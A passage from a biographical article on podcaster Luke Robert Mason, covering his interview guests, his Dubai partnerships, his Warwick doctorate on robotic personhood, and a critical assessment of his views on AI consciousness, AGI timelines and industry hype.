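### Critics of AI and of the industry

Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge who used to work for Amazon, takes nearly the opposite view to Warwick's. Mason interviewed him in July 2024 and released the episode, *Why Machines Can't Replace Us w/ Neil Lawrence*, in February 2025. The title of Lawrence's book, *The Atomic Human*, refers to the ancient Greek idea that if you keep cutting matter, you eventually reach a piece that cannot be divided. He argues that as machines similarly take over one facet of human intelligence after another, they uncover an indivisible core that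 is the essence of humanity. He thinks human intelligence is social and bound up with the body because it evolved under tight physical and mental limits that machines do not share.

The analogy is unfortunate, since physicists did eventually split the atom. What is left after machines take over some abilities depends on how good the machines are at the time, and it could keep shrinking. Lawrence's point about limits is stronger, because a machine that did everything a person can do would still not have lived a human life, with a body that tires and dies. That is a good reason to think a machine cannot replace a friend or a parent, but it would not stop an employer from replacing staff with machines.

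Lawrence also warned against relying on technologies that put efficiency and scale before ethics, and described attempts to upload human consciousness as hubris. Vita-More had told Mason that she wanted to upload herself, but only once the technology was ready. Mason's decision to host both guests does not show that he shares either view. He has not yet published a transcript of the Lawrence interview, so his side of the conversation is harder to check.

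The human rights lawyer Susie Alegre appeared on the podcast in May 2024. According to Mason's summary, she discussed the threat AI poses to human creativity, the role of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in protecting freedom of thought, and how existing laws could regulate new technology. Using existing laws avoids the wait for parliaments to pass new ones. But the Declaration is not a binding treaty, and human rights law mainly binds states, so it usually applies to technology companies only through national legislation.

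The following month, Cambridge researchers Eleanor Drage and Kerry McInerney used feminist ideas to ask what people mean when they call a technology "good". They want to reform AI more than oppose it. Drage teaches ethics to people who work in AI, and was building a free tool to help companies comply with the European Union's AI Act.

### Partners in London and Dubai

Mason recorded several of the 2024 episodes at public events with London partners. According to the *FUTURES Podcast* listing on Apple, SPACE4 partnered on the episode with Drage and McInerney, Engage Works on the one with Alegre, and SPACE4 and the radical bookshop Housmans on the panel about tech billionaires. He had also recorded two interviews at the Royal Society's Neural Interfaces Summit in September 2023. In one, the legal scholar Nita Farahany argued for a right to cognitive liberty and urged the public to demand access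 to their own brain data. In the other, Conor Russomanno, whose company measures brain activity, discussed the ethics of doing so.

The largest partnership has been with the Dubai Future Foundation, a government body. FUTURES Podcast credits it as partner on six bonus episodes. Mason recorded them on 19 and 20 November 2024 at the Dubai Future Forum, held at the Museum of the Future, and released them with video versions the following January. The guests were Maes, the artist Pierre-Christophe Gam, the philosopher Koert van Mensvoort, the architect Liam Young, Jane Lawton of the Earth Species Project, which uses AI to decode animal communication, and Adam El Rafey, a 14-year-old education reform campaigner. These interviews are much shorter than usual, mostly between 18 and 28 minutes. It is unclear from the credits who chose the guests or whether the foundation paid.

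Mason made two more episodes at the World Governments Summit in February 2026. The geneticist Adrian Woolfson discussed designing new species, and Paul Foster, the head of the Global Esports Federation, talked about esports as a tool of economic development and diplomacy. The credits list the Dubai Future Foundation as partner for Woolfson's episode and the summit as partner for Foster's.

Eight of the twelve episodes released between January 2025 and April 2026 were from these two Dubai events. Nothing in the published summaries suggests that the hosts influenced what anyone said. But it is hard to ask awkward questions about a government in a short interview at its own conference, and Mason was not a confrontational interviewer.

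## Doctoral research on robots and stated views on AI

The podcast slowed down in the summer of 2022, probably in part because Mason returned to Warwick as a student. The university lists him in the 2022 cohort of its doctoral training scheme on a "1+3" award, which normally means a one-year master's followed by three years of doctoral research. He belongs to the Centre for Interdisciplinary Methodologies. The Economic and Social Research Council, Britain's public funder of social science, pays for his studentship.

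The University of Warwick's *Luke Robert Mason (PhD Student)*, the centre's page on him, also lists an MA in Social Science Research with distinction. The MA was presumably the first year of the award. It is his second master's degree and his first recorded training in social research, which he needed for a thesis that includes an experiment with the public.

Mason does not seem to have finished the doctorate. In November 2025 he told an audience at Warwick that he was back doing a PhD, and *Luke Robert Mason* (2026), London Tech Week's speaker page for a session on 10 June, still describes him as studying towards it. Speakers' biographies often go out of date, but this one is plausible because three years of full-time research after a master's year would end in about autumn 2026, and many doctoral students take longer.

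### Steve Fuller, from lecturer to supervisor

Mason has two supervisors, Noortje Marres and Steve Fuller. Marres is a sociologist who studies how people get involved in public questions about technology, which is close to the method of the thesis. Fuller trained in the history and philosophy of science and has written several books on transhumanism. Mason was 18 when they met.

Mason described his relationship with Fuller at the Warwick event, which FUTURES Podcast released as an episode in April 2026. It began when Mason was an undergraduate, between 2008 and 2011, and Fuller was one of the first Warwick academics whose books he could actually read. In 2011 he introduced Fuller to Twitter, where Fuller had posted about 43,000 times by the time of the event. Fuller spoke at the Virtual Futures revival that June, and in October the two were in the same session at Beyond Human. They later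 shared a stage at the launch of Fuller's book on post-truth.

Fuller has also been on the FUTURES Podcast at least four times. He was the guest on episode 3, from the old Virtual Futures Podcast, and returned in June 2020 to discuss Nietzsche and transhumanism. *Human Extinction w/ Dr. Émile P. Torres & Prof. Steve Fuller* (2024) paired him with Torres, a philosopher and prominent critic of transhumanism. The Warwick recording was the fourth. Mason has also recommended him to other hosts, including Briar Prestidge, an entrepreneur who presents the technology podcast Hyperscale.

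Fuller, one of Mason's supervisors, is also a long-standing collaborator whose books Mason helps to publicise. That probably makes supervision easier, but it may also make it harder for Mason to reject Fuller's ideas, so it is useful that Marres supervises him as well.

Mason's view of what counts as human clearly shows Fuller's influence. In the 2020 episode of the FUTURES Podcast, Fuller contrasted two ideas. One ties being human to having a human body and senses. The other, which he traced to the ancient Greeks, treats "human" as a set of properties, such as reason, that people usually acquire through education and that some people were thought unable to acquire. Mason started from the second idea when he explained his research on Hyperscale. He called "human" a label, pointed out that for much of history people did not consider slaves human, and suggested that robots or animals might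 one day receive the label.

The history is right, but it supports the case for robots less than it seems to. The case for including slaves rested on the fact that they could always think and suffer, and their owners were wrong to deny what followed from that. Nobody has established similar facts about a robot. But the example does show that people with power over others are bad judges of who deserves moral consideration, which is a good reason to look carefully before ruling robots out.

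Fuller and Mason disagree more about what machines can do now. In his own Hyperscale episode (dated 18 January 2024 in *Hyperscale by Briar Prestidge*), Fuller said that people had already made machines that could basically replace them, and that people would have to find some other way of being valuable. Mason's later interview shows that he thinks human-level machines are a long way off.

### The thesis on robotic personhood

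Mason's thesis has the working title "Robotic Personhood", with a subtitle about how public engagement can shape the legal and ethical position of robots. A legal person is anyone or anything that can hold rights and owe duties in its own name. A company, for example, can own property, sign contracts, sue and be sued, although it has no feelings. Legal personhood therefore does not depend on consciousness, and a parliament could grant it to robots without deciding whether they are conscious.

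It is harder to say why a parliament would want to. Philosophy Talk's *Could Robots Be Persons?* (2022) describes a proposal for "electronic personhood", a new legal category meant to settle who is to blame for the actions of robots advanced enough to learn and make decisions by themselves. Stanford Law School's *sails symposium* raises the further possibility of giving artificial agents basic human rights. A robot that is liable for damage needs money or insurance, and its manufacturer might be glad to have it take the blame, but a robot with rights would need interests for those rights to protect. Lawmakers could make robots liable without giving them human rights, as they mostly have with companies.

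Mason's project is about how the public might influence such decisions in the United Kingdom. He plans to begin by using the sociology of AI to map the existing debate about machines and personhood. He will then review recent experiments that brought the public together with robots, to see how each one presented the subject and how it affected people's understanding. The review will help him design his own experiment, in which a robot will prompt people to discuss personhood. He wants to use the experiment to connect public and expert debates and to find out how far public participation can inform policy.

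The robot is the most interesting part of this plan and also the riskiest. People who have just met a machine with a face may be more generous to robots than they would be after reading about an industrial arm. Philosophy Talk asks whether designing machines to look and act like people makes us misplace our empathy, and an experiment with a humanoid could produce that effect and record it as public opinion. Mason could check for this by having another group hold the same discussion without the robot, or with a machine that looks nothing like a person. The published outline does not mention such a comparison. It says he will draw on design research, which often aims to start a good discussion rather than measure what people think. That would be a reasonable aim, but the results would be weaker evidence of what the British public wants.

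The public also cannot settle every question about robots. Its members have as much right as lawyers to an opinion on whether people owe anything to a machine, because that is partly a question of values. But a discussion group is a poor way to find out whether existing law leaves victims of robot accidents without compensation, which is a technical question. Such questions are becoming more practical. The IEEE Robotics and Automation Society's *Robots in Society, Business and Culture* (2026) reported that in May 2026 humanoid robots were running into legal categories and gaps in regulation.

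Neither of Warwick's pages lists a publication or a result from the project, and there is no sign that the experiment has taken place. When Mason spoke to Prestidge, he joked that getting two robots to talk to each other would be "a little empirical study" of the kind he still had to do for his PhD. He has not said publicly whether he thinks robots should be legal persons, perhaps deliberately, since someone who runs a public discussion has a reason to withhold his own answer.

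### Sophia as a character

The Hyperscale interview is the fullest record of Mason's opinions about AI. Prestidge released it on 14 March 2025, but they recorded it in Dubai, probably in November 2024, when Mason was there for the Dubai Future Forum. He told her, for example, about the Earth Species Project, one of whose directors he interviewed at the forum.

Much of the conversation was about Sophia, a humanoid robot made by Hanson Robotics. Prestidge had spent time with Sophia in Philadelphia, where they got matching lightning-bolt tattoos, and she could not help feeling that Sophia was almost real. Mason said he wanted to explore this feeling. He thought humanoid robots were useful because noticing what seems human in them shows people what they value in themselves. He also said he had no proof that Prestidge was conscious.

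He was much less impressed by Sophia's personality, calling her a character whose jokes might come from her designers. One cable runs from her back to a computer, where someone is often programming her, and another runs to a power socket. He compared the people behind Sophia with the team behind Prestidge's public image, and asked whether Prestidge would recognise herself in a chatbot built from her social media posts.

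O'Hara had defended the fake Jon Ronson account in 2012 with a similar comparison, and it is no stronger here. Other people helped to create the public characters of both Prestidge and Sophia, but Prestidge is a person who may object to a bad copy.

"Character" is a good word for Sophia, and anyone tempted to give her rights should know about the person at the computer. The word explains less about robots that generate speech with a language model, because nobody writes their lines in advance. Their developers still shape the character through training, but often cannot predict or explain a particular joke. Prestidge came close to this objection when she said that robots can learn, much as people learn from parents and friends. Mason did not answer it, but said that this was why he loved conversations about the future.

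### Consciousness and ability

Prestidge asked whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks, might arrive within ten years. Mason said he did not believe it would, because we know too little about human beings to predict a machine like them. His main example was consciousness, whose "hard problem", as the philosopher David Chalmers calls it, is to explain why brain activity comes with any experience at all.

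This is a poor argument about AGI. Not knowing what consciousness is leaves us unsure whether a machine will ever feel anything, but it has very little bearing on whether the machine can write software, diagnose an illness or do a scientist's job. Engineers built chess programs that beat every grandmaster without first finding out how grandmasters think, let alone what it is like to be one.

Mason supplied a counterexample himself a little later, when he wondered whether humanoid robots could be "zombies", the philosophers' term for beings that behave just like people but have no experiences. If zombies are possible, a machine could do everything a person does without being conscious, so the hard problem of consciousness is no obstacle to building it.

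He could repair the argument by claiming that consciousness does some mental work that no unconscious process can do. But he would have to name a task that machines without consciousness would fail at, so that people could check, and he did not. He was more likely using "AGI" in a stronger sense, since he told Prestidge that the whole AGI argument was the idea that machines will eventually become conscious. Some people do use the term that way, but most forecasts of AGI are about ability.

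The two questions have become more distinct since he spoke. *Michael Pollan Says AI Isn't Conscious* (Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, 2026) introduces an interview with Pollan, a writer who denies that AI is conscious but thinks that plants might be. It also mentions that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, cannot be sure that his company's chatbot is not conscious. *Nobel-Winning Computer Scientist Says AI Has Become Conscious* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton said in October 2026 that AI had become conscious. These people can all see what the same chatbots do, but they disagree about whether the chatbots are conscious, and Mason was right that nobody knows how to settle that.

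He was too hopeful, though, about what building AGI would teach us. He thought it would show either that consciousness emerges from complex matter or that it existed before matter and guides human evolution. But neither success nor failure would show which theory is right. A machine that behaves exactly like a person could still lack consciousness, and Mason could no more prove that it was conscious than he could prove it of Prestidge. If every attempt fails, the builders may have got the design wrong.

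### Is the brain a computer?

Mason also warned against confusing metaphors with reality. People used to describe the brain as clockwork, with cogs turning, and now they say they are "processing" what they hear. He pointed out that a brain looks nothing like a computer and that nobody can scan one and find the memory of a particular meeting. He borrowed the neuroscientist David Eagleman's idea of staying open to many possibilities, including that the brain works like an antenna and tunes into consciousness from elsewhere.

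The warning is sound, since each age has compared the brain to its most impressive machine, but his evidence is weaker. Calling the brain a computer is a claim about what it does with information, not how it looks. Researchers have also made more progress on memory than he implied. In 2012 Susumu Tonegawa's laboratory at MIT made mice freeze in fear by using light to reactivate brain cells that had been active when the mice learned to be afraid. This is far from reading a person's memory of a meeting, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that memories might not be in the brain at all. Nobody has detected a signal either, which is another problem for the antenna theory.

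Even if the metaphor is false and brains work quite differently from computers, computers may still do the same jobs by other means.

The metaphor matters more for mind uploading, copying a person's mind into a machine, because an upload has to reproduce the brain itself. Prestidge was keen on the idea, but Mason was not. Drawing on a short story by Eagleman, he said that people would want to seal their private digital worlds against interference, and that nobody outside could then tell whether the upload had worked. This is his best objection, and opening the world up would not fully answer it, because a convincing copy might have no experiences. He also cited the computer scientist Edward A. Lee on the racks of servers that one brain would fill, and joked that in a climate crisis the uploaded Prestidge would be the first thing people switched off. The joke depends on his false claim that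 servers for things like AI use more energy than anything else. Data centres use only a small share of the world's electricity, and the cost of computing has fallen for decades.

### The forecast and the charge of hype

Mason's ten years run until about the end of 2034. In April 2025, a few weeks after Prestidge released the interview, the forecasting group AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which progress is much faster. In it, AI takes over most AI research during 2027 and surpasses people at practically every intellectual task by the end of that year.

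The scenario describes only one possible course of events, and some of its authors expected those events to take longer. But if AGI is defined by ability, Mason's forecast would be wrong even if everything happened six years late. He also gave no trend or measurement to support a longer wait. AI has improved quickly since the interview, so his forecast now looks likely to be wrong, unless governments or companies slow the work down or he meant only that machines will not be conscious by then. If he meant consciousness, it may be impossible to say who was right.

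Explaining why other people expected AGI so soon, Mason told Prestidge that the people who say AI will make humans obsolete are the ones building it, and that they want their present work to look like the last step before something enormous. "I think they're still quite a long way away," he said.

Companies that need investors do have a motive to exaggerate, because they benefit from seeming close to a breakthrough. But people with that motive can still be roughly right. Mason did not compare the builders' earlier forecasts with what happened, which is how to find out whether they are.

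People other than the builders also talk this way, including the AI Futures Project, which does not sell AI. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI, and by Landymore's account he now thinks people must get on AI's side or be "toast". Fuller, Mason's supervisor, had told Prestidge a year earlier that machines could already replace people. They may all be mistaken, but none of them runs an AI company, so a sales pitch does not explain their claims.

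### What he has said since

Mason's later remarks on AI are brief and mostly questions. At the Warwick event in November 2025, he said that social media platforms had fewer and fewer human users, and that the propagandists and conspiracists people see there are AI chatbots that "ape the language that has come before". This is close to the "post-user net" he talked about in 2011. He then asked Fuller whether such tools could produce new knowledge and show people which problems to work on.

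Fuller thought they could. He argued that most academic work goes almost unread because researchers crowd into fashionable subjects, whereas an AI can in principle search all of it without that prejudice and find answers nobody has explored. If he is right, "ape" is too dismissive, because a connection between two forgotten papers can be new even when the papers are old. But Fuller was too quick to call AI unprejudiced, because a model that learns from academic writing can also learn which subjects academics consider important. Mason did not take a side.

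Mason is not known to have commented on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, or on how governments should regulate AI. He has interviewed people who work on these subjects, including Jaan Tallinn and Susie Alegre. He came closest to addressing catastrophic risk when Prestidge said that people hear AI is going to kill us all. He replied that such stories affect how people think about the future and that there are political reasons for spreading them. He did not say whether he thought the danger was real.
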